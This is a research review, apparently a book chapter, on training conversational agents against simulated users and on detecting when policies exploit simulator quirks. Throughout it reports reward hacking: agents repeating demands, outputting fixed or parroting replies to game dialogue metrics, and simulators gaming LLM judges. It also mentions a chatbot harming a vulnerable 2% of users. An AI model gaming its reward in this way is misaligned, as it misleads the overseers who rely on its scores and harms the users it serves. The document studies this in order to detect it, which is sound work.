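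Developers can add some of these missing steps to the reward. In *SENTINEL* (2026), which also trains agents on retail tasks, the agent loses 0.5 of its reward if it changes the database before completing the required authentication steps. A program can check this from the agent's recorded actions. Consent is harder to check because it appears only in the wording of the conversation.

### Training the customer before the agent

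Wang and colleagues, who proved the limit on the transfer gap, tried to remove the simulator's quirks before training the assistant. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the user's messages in recorded conversations, and called the result an aligned simulator. They then kept it fixed while a smaller assistant, Gemma-3-4B, learned by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another copy of the assistant with the original Qwen model playing the user, guided only by a prompt.

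The assistants had two tasks, document editing and mathematics, which involved no database but had definite targets. In document editing, the reward was the finished document's BLEU score against a reference version. In mathematics, a language model that had the correct answer graded the assistant's final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. A different and much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in the final tests.

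| Training of the assistant | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Aligned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing than it was before training. Its output also grew from about 2,500 tokens per conversation to 4,000, while the assistant trained with the aligned simulator used about 2,300. In mathematics, training with either simulator improved the assistant, and the difference between the two was small compared with the variation between repeated tests.

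Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to prompted simulators that accept wrong answers or reveal the correct one too early. This could explain the editing result, because the simulator's prompt includes the reference document. An assistant that learned to wait for the simulator to reveal pieces of that document would score well in training but badly with a user who withheld them. But the paper contains no example of an assistant doing this, and its sample conversations come only from the mathematics task, where the prompted simulator worked fairly well.

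The evidence that the aligned simulator resembles people is weaker still. The main text describes its training data as human conversations, but according to the appendix, Qwen3-235B wrote the user's side of these 16,028 conversations about editing and 1,860 about mathematics. The same model then played the user in the tests and judged the mathematical answers. The aligned simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, so an assistant trained with it had practised with an imitation of that user. The editing result still shows that the choice of simulator can decide whether training helps or harms, but it can't show that aligning the simulator closes the gap with people.

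*MIMESIS* offers a fairer test between simulators. Its simulated user learned from real human conversations, and the researchers tested the agents with nine other simulated users not used to train them. Across eight kinds of task, agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1 points, and agents trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5. The second group scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Agents that also learned from coaching notes based on the new simulator's private reasoning averaged 31.1.

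These results don't show that the first group had overfitted to GPT-5.5, because they don't include that group's scores with GPT-5.5. Those agents scored 26.9 with its successor, GPT-5.6, only slightly above their average, so they seem to have gained little from practising with a related model. The new simulator may simply have given its agents more useful practice, for instance by leaving preferences unstated or changing its requirements partway through. The researchers compared the simulator's behaviour with real people's, but they tested its agents only with other language models.

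## Why simulated users have weaknesses that training finds

The quirks in these cases have six main causes, and many simulators have more than one.

### Six causes

An imitation model learns how people react only to situations that occur in its recorded conversations. People in the Facebook recordings presumably seldom faced a partner who made the same demand every turn, so the model had few examples of how to respond to one. Lewis and colleagues found that 76% of the messages it wrote in conversations with itself appeared word for word in the recordings, so it probably answered repeated demands with replies from the recordings too. Chawla and colleagues showed that the training partner caused the agents' stubbornness, but nobody has retrained that partner on recordings with more refusals, so the role of the data can still only be inferred. The evidence is more direct in reference games,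 where researchers measured how confident a fixed listener was when given nonsense it had never seen.

When both sides learn, neither needs a quirk at the start, because each adapts to the other's accidental mistakes. Jacob and colleagues proved that this can produce a private code in a two-word game. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect in a larger game as the gap between the trained listener's success and people's. The Facebook agents are a weaker example, because the 2017 paper reports their drift without measuring it, and similar agents later lost their English even when their partner was fixed.

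Many simulators also lack patience that can run out, lasting memory, suspicion, or a way to leave. The best evidence is about leaving. People walked away from stubborn negotiators far more often than the simulated partner did. The simulated maths students couldn't be given a delayed test because they had no lasting memory, but no study has compared their memory with that of schoolchildren. The claims about patience and suspicion are mostly conjecture. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to hang up on a system that asked for everything at once, and a person falsely told that a booking had succeeded might ask for a ticket number, but neither study tested these reactions.

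A simulator with little variety repeats its replies, so a phrase that works once for a policy keeps working. The main evidence is the temperature experiment in *LOGIGEN*, although it used only one training run per temperature. The paper's tasks were already varied, and some customers were stubborn or held false beliefs. So the missing variety was in how the simulated customer replied to a given message, and adding more tasks would not fix that.

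Language models are also agreeable, probably in part because their developers train them to be helpful assistants. Zhou and colleagues found that agreeable customers raise an agent's success rate even without training. It is less certain that policies learn to exploit this agreeableness, since Wang and colleagues blame such exploitation for their editing assistant's poor results but show no example of it.

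If the simulator also assigns the reward, a quirk can raise the score without changing anything else in the conversation. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings is an extreme example, although they wrote the users' preferences into the prompts. Letting the simulator score replies isn't always harmful. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulated users assess each reply as they converse. Small assistants trained on these assessments met more of the requirements in WildBench, a test built from real chatbot conversations, than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores. The test involved no live users, so it doesn't rule out that the assistants also learned to please the simulator.

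### How different a simulator must be

A simple bound relates the transfer gap to how much the simulator's replies differ from people's. Suppose that after every possible history (everything said so far in a conversation), the simulator's distribution of replies is within $\varepsilon$ of people's in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of replies. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and people walk away 30% of the time after some message, the simulator must walk away between 20% and 40% of the time. Suppose also that the partner takes $K$ turns and that the total reward is between 0 and $R$.

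Now imagine two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with the simulator, in which the policy makes the same random choices. As long as the two histories match, the partners' replies come from distributions at most $\varepsilon$ apart. One can then link the random draws so that the replies differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, while each partner still gives every reply as often as before. Over $K$ turns, the probability that the conversations ever diverge is at most $K\varepsilon$. If they never diverge, they earn the same reward, and if they do, their rewards differ by at most $R$. Therefore

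$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{human}}(\pi)| \le RK\varepsilon$$

The negotiator that Lewis and colleagues trained for reward and equipped with rollouts averaged 8.3 points with the simulated partner and 4.6 with people, a gap of 3.7. The maximum score was 10. Its conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, about half of them the partner's, so assume $K=4$. Then $3.7 \le 10 \times 4 \times \varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 0.09. After at least one history, then, the probability of some set of replies, such as all refusals, differed by 9 percentage points or more between the model and people. (Counting the partner's entry of the final split as a fifth turn lowers this to about 7 points.)

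The calculation gives a minimum, and the real difference may have been much larger for a few histories, such as those where the agent had already made the same demand three times. The bound can also be loose. In the earlier invented example, the simulated partner accepted a repeated demand 20% of the time and never left, while the person accepted 10% of the time and left 30% of the time. Their response distributions are 0.3 apart. Over three attempts, the bound allows a gap of 9 points, but the actual gap is 2.9. From the fourth attempt on, the bound exceeds 10 points, so it rules nothing out.

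The limit from Wang and colleagues grows faster with the length of the conversation because it allows for reward at every turn. It also uses the average error over the policy's conversations with people, not the largest error for any conversation history.

### Why accuracy on recorded conversations is not enough

Developers can't check every history, so they often measure how well a simulator predicts people in recorded conversations. A low average error on those recordings doesn't guarantee a small gap. Suppose one recorded history in 1,000 contains the same demand three times in a row, and the simulator differs from people by 0.5 after those histories but matches them perfectly after all others. Its average error on the recordings is 0.0005. Using that average as $\varepsilon$, with $R=10$ and $K=4$, would give a gap of at most 0.02 points. But a policy that repeats its demand in every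 conversation reaches such a history every time, and its gap could be as large as 5 points.

Reward training tends to move a policy towards histories like these. Moves that lead to histories where the simulator is too generous earn more reward than they should and become more common, while those that lead to histories where it is too harsh become rarer. As a result, the policy's dialogues contain more and more of the errors that favour it. The average in Wang and colleagues' limit covers the right histories, but it changes as the policy learns, so a measurement made before training doesn't limit the gap afterwards.

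Suh and colleagues found that such differences can grow within a conversation. They compared an assistant trained with an imitation model as the user to one trained with a prompted language model whose first message came from a real user. When the prompted model played the user in testing, the gap between the assistants' scores was about the same in short and long conversations. When the imitation model played the user, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, and the one trained with the prompted model declined faster. They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, which would keep the policy closer to histories that people produce. They also suggest retraining the simulator as the policy changes.

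### How language models differ from people in the user's role

Measurements from 2026 show how agreeable and uniform simulated users are. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared simulated chatbot users with real ones from WildChat. They split each user's request into pieces of information and recorded when the user mentioned each one. The first four rows of the table come from the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, and the last two come from Gul and colleagues.

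| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Share of the request in the first message | 56% | 70% to 77% (two prompted models) |
| Median words per piece of information | 34 | 77 to 190 (six prompted models) |

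Zhou and colleagues classified turns using word lists and text patterns, so their figures are approximate. GPT-4o is an old model, but the gap remains in newer ones. Gul and colleagues ran three detectors trained to tell human text from machine text, and counted a simulated conversation as natural if at least one detector put the probability that it was human above 50%. The best prompted model, GPT-5.6-Sol, met this criterion in 10.2% of conversations.

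Simulated users also rate agents more generously than real users do. When GPT-5.1 rated the same customer-service conversations as the people who had taken part, it scored the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall quality higher by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. This overrating matters most when the simulator's rating is used as the reward.

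*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) studied variety more directly. The researchers gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users who wanted help with coding or writing. A language model described how each real and simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and responded to answers, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers compared how real and simulated users were spread across the clusters using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, while the simulators differed from real users by 0.246 to 0.608 on coding and 0.411 to 0.660 on writing.

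Most of the simulators behaved similarly, so replacing one with another may add little variety. Combining two that behaved differently brought the mixture closer to people than either was alone. But low variety explains only part of the gap between simulators and people. Mehri and colleagues measured separately how far simulators missed common human behaviour and how far they showed behaviour rare in people, and found the two about equally large. Part of the gap may also come from the assistants, because the simulated users talked to a recent Qwen model while the real users had talked to other, mostly older models.

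In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model without assistant training resembled people more closely than the version with it. This supports the idea that assistant training causes some of the quirks, though the test covered only one pair of models.

Rankings of simulators depend on the task. In Mehri and colleagues' study, HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to respond as people do, nearly matched the best simulator on coding. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 46.9 on the 100-point index of similarity to people, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues think that specialised models like this one struggle to follow the detailed instructions. UserLM-8B, another specialised model, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

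A simulator can also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and reports the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. It also found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

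### Quirks that simulators acquire in training

Developers can train a simulator to behave more like a person, but if a language model judges its replies, the simulator may learn to exploit the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next turn in everyday conversations. A copy of the same model scored each prediction against what the person had written, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

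The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the simulator reasoned before replying, but the simulator became worse at predicting people. The average log probability it gave to their real replies fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. It wrote long monologues, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns word for word. It also used brackets to fit several possible replies into one turn. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, new ones appeared. The habits worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

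Training the simulator to give real replies a higher probability avoided the problem. Ordinary imitation training raised their average log probability to −1.72, and a version that rewarded reasoning only when it helped to predict the real reply reached −1.24. In a blind test with 100 conversations, two people preferred the simulated reply to the real one 36.5% of the time before training, 47.3% after imitation training and 49.8% after training that rewarded useful reasoning. They never preferred a reply from either simulator trained on the judge's scores.

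Gul and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They began with an imitation model that passed their naturalness test in 68.2% of conversations, then used reinforcement learning to make it convey its entire assigned request. With no reward for naturalness, the pass rate fell to 42.0%. Rewarding the simulator for fooling a fixed detector lowered it to 11.3%, and rewards from language-model judges gave 14.0% and 24.5%. In early runs with a fixed detector, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to write much longer messages over fewer turns.

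Retraining the detector every 25 steps raised the pass rate to 71.8%, but a conversation passed if just one of three detectors classified it as real. Detectors trained specifically on each simulator gave the final simulator's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, down from 25.3% for the original imitation model. Real conversations averaged 96.4%. The final simulator conveyed requests much more reliably, but it also seems to have developed regular patterns that a specialised detector could recognise.

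Judges can still be useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a very large Qwen model compare each simulated reply with the real user's and rate from 1 to 7 which one the person had written. In early runs, the judge rated the simulator's replies as more human than the real ones, so the researchers gave no extra reward for scores above 5 and penalised replies of unusual length. They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. In chatbot conversations, people chose the simulated one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only had imitation training. A perfect copy would be chosen half the time, so the 57% suggests a small but regular difference. Perhaps the simulator matches people's idea of a human user better than real users do.

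None of these three studies trained an assistant against the resulting simulators, so it is only a conjecture that a policy would exploit the acquired quirks. Still, a simulated user that keeps affirming what it hears seems easy to exploit.

### Whether more realistic simulators help

The strongest evidence that realism helps comes from Suh and colleagues. Their assistant improved with people when it had trained on an imitation model but not when it had trained on a prompted one. They also tried two ways to make the prompted model more realistic, either starting each conversation with a real user's first message or giving the model random personas, such as an impatient user. They tested every assistant on WildBench, where each conversation has a checklist of what a good answer should do, and with a held-out simulator trained on later conversations with other chatbots.

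| Training simulator | Checklist items met | Score with held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Prompted model | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Prompted model, real first messages | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| Prompted model, random personas | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Imitation model | 61.5% | 82.8 |

Both measures rose with each step towards realism. Using a newer and larger language model for the role-playing brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the imitation model from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of checklist items met from 60.7% to 64.8%. Compared with the basic prompted model, the imitation model helped most in creative writing, role play and editing. It made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

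These results show that realistic practice produces better assistants, but they don't show that it does so by preventing exploitation. The imitation model may have helped by exposing its assistant to a wider range of situations. The assistant trained with the basic prompted model also gained 12 points with the held-out simulator, although people didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant. The same judges supplied its training reward and scored that test, so it may have learned to please the judges as well as the simulator. On WildBench, which used different judges, it gained only 2.5 percentage points.

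Making a simulator more realistic is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated customer's prompt to correct the differences they had found between it and people. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Reinforcement learning worked better in *MIMESIS*, where training on 13 realistic behaviours raised a similar measure from 73.9 to 80.2 without making the simulator uncooperative in ordinary conversations.

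Learning from human data doesn't guarantee that a simulated user will be a better training partner. Most of the booking policies that Shi and colleagues trained with simulated users following hand-written rules did better with people than those trained with simulated users that had learned from human conversations. Chawla and colleagues halved the number of people who walked away from their negotiator by training it with another stubborn agent, which was no more human than the partner it replaced.

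## How exploitation of a simulator is detected

A rising training score doesn't show whether a policy has learned a skill or found a quirk. A sensible procedure for telling which starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Read the conversations that earned the most reward.
2. Measure how much the policy repeats itself and how far its language has moved from people's.
3. Test saved checkpoints (copies of the policy from different stages of training) with held-out simulators, which took no part in training.
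4. Change one suspected quirk and test again.
5. Test the policy with people.

### Reading transcripts and measuring repetition

Reading a few dozen top-scoring conversations takes a few hours and can reveal crude exploits. Schatzmann and colleagues, for example, inspected the moves of their three booking policies and found that all of them asked for everything at once, which no simulator penalised. It also helps to read conversations about the same tasks from before training, because some tasks earn high reward simply by being easy.

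Reading transcripts shows what the policy does, but not whether that behaviour earned the reward. It also misses exploits that look normal, such as a fluent, true caption that has a private meaning between a speaker and its trained listener.

Some exploits become obvious only across many conversations. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced several by training a chatbot, Blenderbot, to maximise its scores on automatic dialogue metrics. These metrics are models that score a proposed reply in the context of a conversation. The researchers ran the training ten times for each of the 18 combinations of six metrics and three collections of conversations, and kept the highest-scoring run for each.

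In 13 combinations, the chatbot learned to give a fixed response whatever the other speaker had written. In three, it became a "parrot" that copied parts of the conversation, and in two, it learned a pattern, a fixed template that it filled with words from the conversation. The table gives an example of each from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The first two metrics have a maximum of 1, and the third uses a different scale.

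| Strategy | Metric | Chatbot before training | People's replies | Strategy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.985 |
| Parrot | USR retrieval | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| Pattern | USR full | 4.951 | 7.904 | 7.091 |

The learned strategy outscored people's replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. The fixed response in the table was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" It would fit a conversation about cars, but the chatbot also gave it after a message about a meeting at work, and it scored 0.99 on the metric.

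On the same collection, USR retrieval's scores correlated at 0.56 with people's ratings of ordinary replies, the highest of the six metrics. It still gave the parrot an almost perfect score, because ordinary replies seldom include the kind that training finds.

Deriu and colleagues also tried to recognise the strategies with a program. It reported a fixed response if more than 70% of replies were identical, a parrot if the replies overlapped heavily with the conversation, and a pattern if they overlapped moderately and used a small vocabulary. The program reached a conclusion in 13 of the 18 cases. In one of the others, the chatbot kept using the same words in different orders, so few replies matched exactly.

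Such counts take almost no effort once the conversations exist. Measures of language drift, like those from the reference games, also detect lost grammar or meaning, but they require human text for comparison. Neither kind of measure detects a policy that uses varied, ordinary English to exploit a quirk.

Before the main training, developers can look for quirks in the simulator by training a spare policy against it without the usual restraints, such as supervised updates on human dialogues. They repeat this from several random starts and examine the behavior each policy learns. If a policy earns high reward for behavior most people would reject, the developers have probably found a quirk. This takes several extra training runs, and the search is harder than with a metric because each of the simulator's answers affects the rest of the dialogue. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the simulator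 is sound, and the main policy may not exploit the quirks that the search finds.

### Testing checkpoints with other simulators

The cross-simulator grids for booking systems compared finished policies, but testing several checkpoints during training also shows when a problem begins. In the temperature experiment in *LOGIGEN*, the agent's success with an unfamiliar customer rose for hundreds of training steps before it fell, so a test of one early checkpoint would have missed the decline.

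| Training simulator | Held-out simulators | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score rises | Score rises | Real skill |
| Score rises | Flat or falls | Not tested | Exploitation or overfitting |
| Score rises | Score rises | Flat or falls | A quirk that the simulators share |
| Score rises | Score rises | Not tested | Real skill or a shared quirk |
| Score rises | Flat or falls | Score rises | Held-out simulators that differ from people |

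The tutor that Chang and colleagues trained fits the fourth row because it improved with all three simulated students but never taught a real one. The two assistants that Suh and colleagues tested with people fit the first and third rows. The table below gives each assistant's gain over the untrained assistant on a 100-point scale.

| Simulator used in the test | Trained with prompted model | Trained with imitation model |
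|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Prompted model, real first messages | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| Prompted model, random personas | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Imitation model | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Held-out imitation model | 11.9 | 21.7 |

Both assistants improved with all five simulators, but people preferred only the second to the untrained assistant. The size of the gains gave some indication of this difference. The first assistant's gain was about 40% smaller with the held-out simulator than with its own, while the second assistant's gain never fell below 20 points.

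The first assistant may also have learned to please the judges, and rescoring the same conversations with different judges would be an easy way to check this.

Small differences between checkpoints can easily be noise. In *Not Every User Says It All*, one trained agent succeeded in 46.1% of conversations in its first test and 37.3% in both repeats. The first result had suggested a large lead over another agent, but that lead disappeared in the repeats. Comparing two policies task by task also helps, because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty.

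Testing with several simulators mostly takes computing time. Testing eight checkpoints with four simulators on 34 tasks, three times each, takes 3,264 conversations. If developers use one simulator to choose the best checkpoint, they need another for the final test, because the selection favours checkpoints that happen to suit the first simulator.

### Comparing the simulator with people

Transcripts may suggest which quirk a policy is using. Developers can also look for candidate quirks by comparing the simulator's behaviour with people's, as several audit methods from 2026 do.

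Zhou and colleagues propose their 100-point index as a check to run before relying on a simulator. It averages six scores. Four cover how the simulator communicates, shares information, asks for clarification and reacts to errors. The others compare the agent's success rates and the ratings that users give it. For each behaviour, the comparison is

$$100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate. The politeness rates given earlier, 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, produce a score of about 48. The separate scores are more useful than the average for finding a quirk. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall, scored only 45.1 for communication style.

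*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a "behavioural fingerprint" of 19 features, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the fingerprints of real customers from those of a standard simulated customer. They then used the classifier's scores and a measure of variety to search for personas that made the simulator more realistic.

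Human readers judged the improved simulator's messages to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers' messages. On retail tasks, however, the classifier gave the improved simulator an average probability of 78% of being human, compared with 95% for real people. Readers can therefore miss consistent differences that a program detects. The developers also warn that a search can exploit what the classifier fails to detect, so they added the measure of variety.

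These audits need a collection of human conversations. They show how a simulator differs from people, but not whether a policy exploits the difference. They can also miss how the simulator reacts to behaviour that only a trained policy shows, so developers should repeat them on the trained policy's conversations. *MIMESIS* recommends judging a simulator by its resemblance to people and by how well policies trained with it perform with other users.

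### Changing one quirk

Suppose the transcripts suggest that a negotiator earns its reward by repeating demands. To test this, developers edit the simulated partner so that it refuses a repeated demand as often as people do, and leave everything else alone. They then compare the policy from before training, $\pi_0$, with the trained policy, $\pi_1$, using both versions of the partner:

$$\bigl[J_{\text{original}}(\pi_1)-J_{\text{original}}(\pi_0)\bigr]-\bigl[J_{\text{edited}}(\pi_1)-J_{\text{edited}}(\pi_0)\bigr]$$

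Suppose training raised the score from 5.0 to 8.0 with the original partner, but only from 4.8 to 5.2 with the edited one. The gains are 3.0 and 0.4 points, so 2.6 points of the improvement depended on the partner giving in to repetition. The comparison needs the policy from before training because the edited partner may be harder for any policy.

Changing only one of the simulator's reactions can identify the cause, which the other tests cannot do. If the gain then differs by more than the noise, the difference must come from that reaction. Transcripts show that a behaviour and a high reward occurred together, but not that one produced the other. Switching to a different simulator changes the wording, the patience and the amount of information at once, so a drop in score could come from any of them. Tests with people have the same problem, because people differ from the simulator in even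 more ways.

Changing only one reaction is hard when the simulated user is a prompted language model. *Not Every User Says It All* points out that a prompt asking for vaguer replies also changes what the simulated user knows, wants and does, and so does switching to a larger or smaller model. The paper instead hides sentences after the simulator has replied, which changes only what the agent reads.

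In another test, 150 unfinished conversations were copied at points where a detail seemed to have been hidden, and each copy was continued four times under each condition. Restoring the full reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Having the agent ask once for a repeat gave 41% of that improvement.

A later check found that in 39 of the 150 conversations the program had not hidden any required booking detail. Restoring the reply still raised the reward by 7.7 points in those cases, perhaps because the hidden sentences contained preferences. Anyone who runs such a test should check what the edit changed, because it can affect the reward without hiding what the researchers think it hides.

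The same copying method would work for detecting exploitation. Developers could stop a conversation just after the negotiator repeats its demand and copy it. They could then continue some copies with the simulator's own answer and others with a typical human refusal, and compare the rewards.

Some simulators make it easier to change one thing at a time. The simulated student built by Chang and colleagues stores traits such as perseverance separately from its knowledge, so a developer could lower one trait and keep the rest. With other simulators, someone has to write the edit, and every edit needs a new round of conversations. The test also covers only quirks that somebody suspects. It shows that the reward depends on a reaction, but showing that the reaction is unrealistic requires evidence about how real people respond.

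### Testing with people

Only a test with people can show whether a policy's gain in simulation carries over to real users. The test should also include the policy from before training, use the same tasks for both policies, and assign participants to them at random, so that any difference comes from the training.

The 2017 negotiators show how many conversations this takes. The imitation agent reached a deal with people in 76.5% of games, and the agent with reward training and rollouts did so in 57.2%. Suppose these are the true rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The usual approximation for the number of dialogues needed per system is

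$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the two systems were equally good, the study would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.180+0.245)}{0.193^2}\approx 90$$

So the study needs about 90 dialogues with each system, or 180 in all. If the fall were half as large, it would need nearly 340 per system.

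The formula assumes that the dialogues are independent. If each participant holds six dialogues, and any two with the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of dialogues doubles to about 180 per system.

A smaller effect needs a much larger study. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, 36 people held 239 chats with two customer-service agents. The agent whose training included the more realistic simulated customers succeeded 36.4% of the time, against 29.5% for the other. If the chats were evenly divided, the margin of error on this 6.9-point difference is about 12 points either way. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take more than 700 chats per agent. (The researchers also report that the odds of success doubled once they compared the agents within each task, which is stronger evidence than the simple percentages.)

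A finding of no improvement with people also has a margin of error. People preferred the first assistant trained by Suh and colleagues 50.6% of the time, with a 95% interval from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small real improvement is still possible.

The results also depend on how success is measured. Zhou and colleagues found that when the automatic check marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 70.6% of the time. A study should therefore report both the measure used in training, so that the scores are comparable, and people's judgements.

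Human tests are expensive, but they don't have to cover every task. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same with human users.

### Harm that an average hides

The average outcome can improve even when a new policy harms a few users. If the policy makes the outcome 0.2 points better for 98% of users and 5 points worse for the other 2%, the average still rises by about 0.1 points.

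The earlier chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour in 2% of simulated users would be hard to catch this way. Among 90 randomly chosen users, about two would belong to such a group, and there is a 16% chance that none would. Collecting 90 conversations with members of the group would take about 4,500 conversations. If a study of 90 users finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.3%, at 95% confidence.

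Splitting the scores by group doesn't help if the score is the user's approval, because the users that chatbot harmed were the ones who rewarded it for it. The study needs a separate measure of harm, and someone has to read the worst conversations as well as the highest-reward ones.

Developers can also look for such harm by testing a policy on pairs of simulated users who differ in a single clue, as Williams and colleagues did with the restaurant owner. Much of this checking has to happen in simulation, because it would be hard to justify recruiting vulnerable people to test a policy that may harm them.
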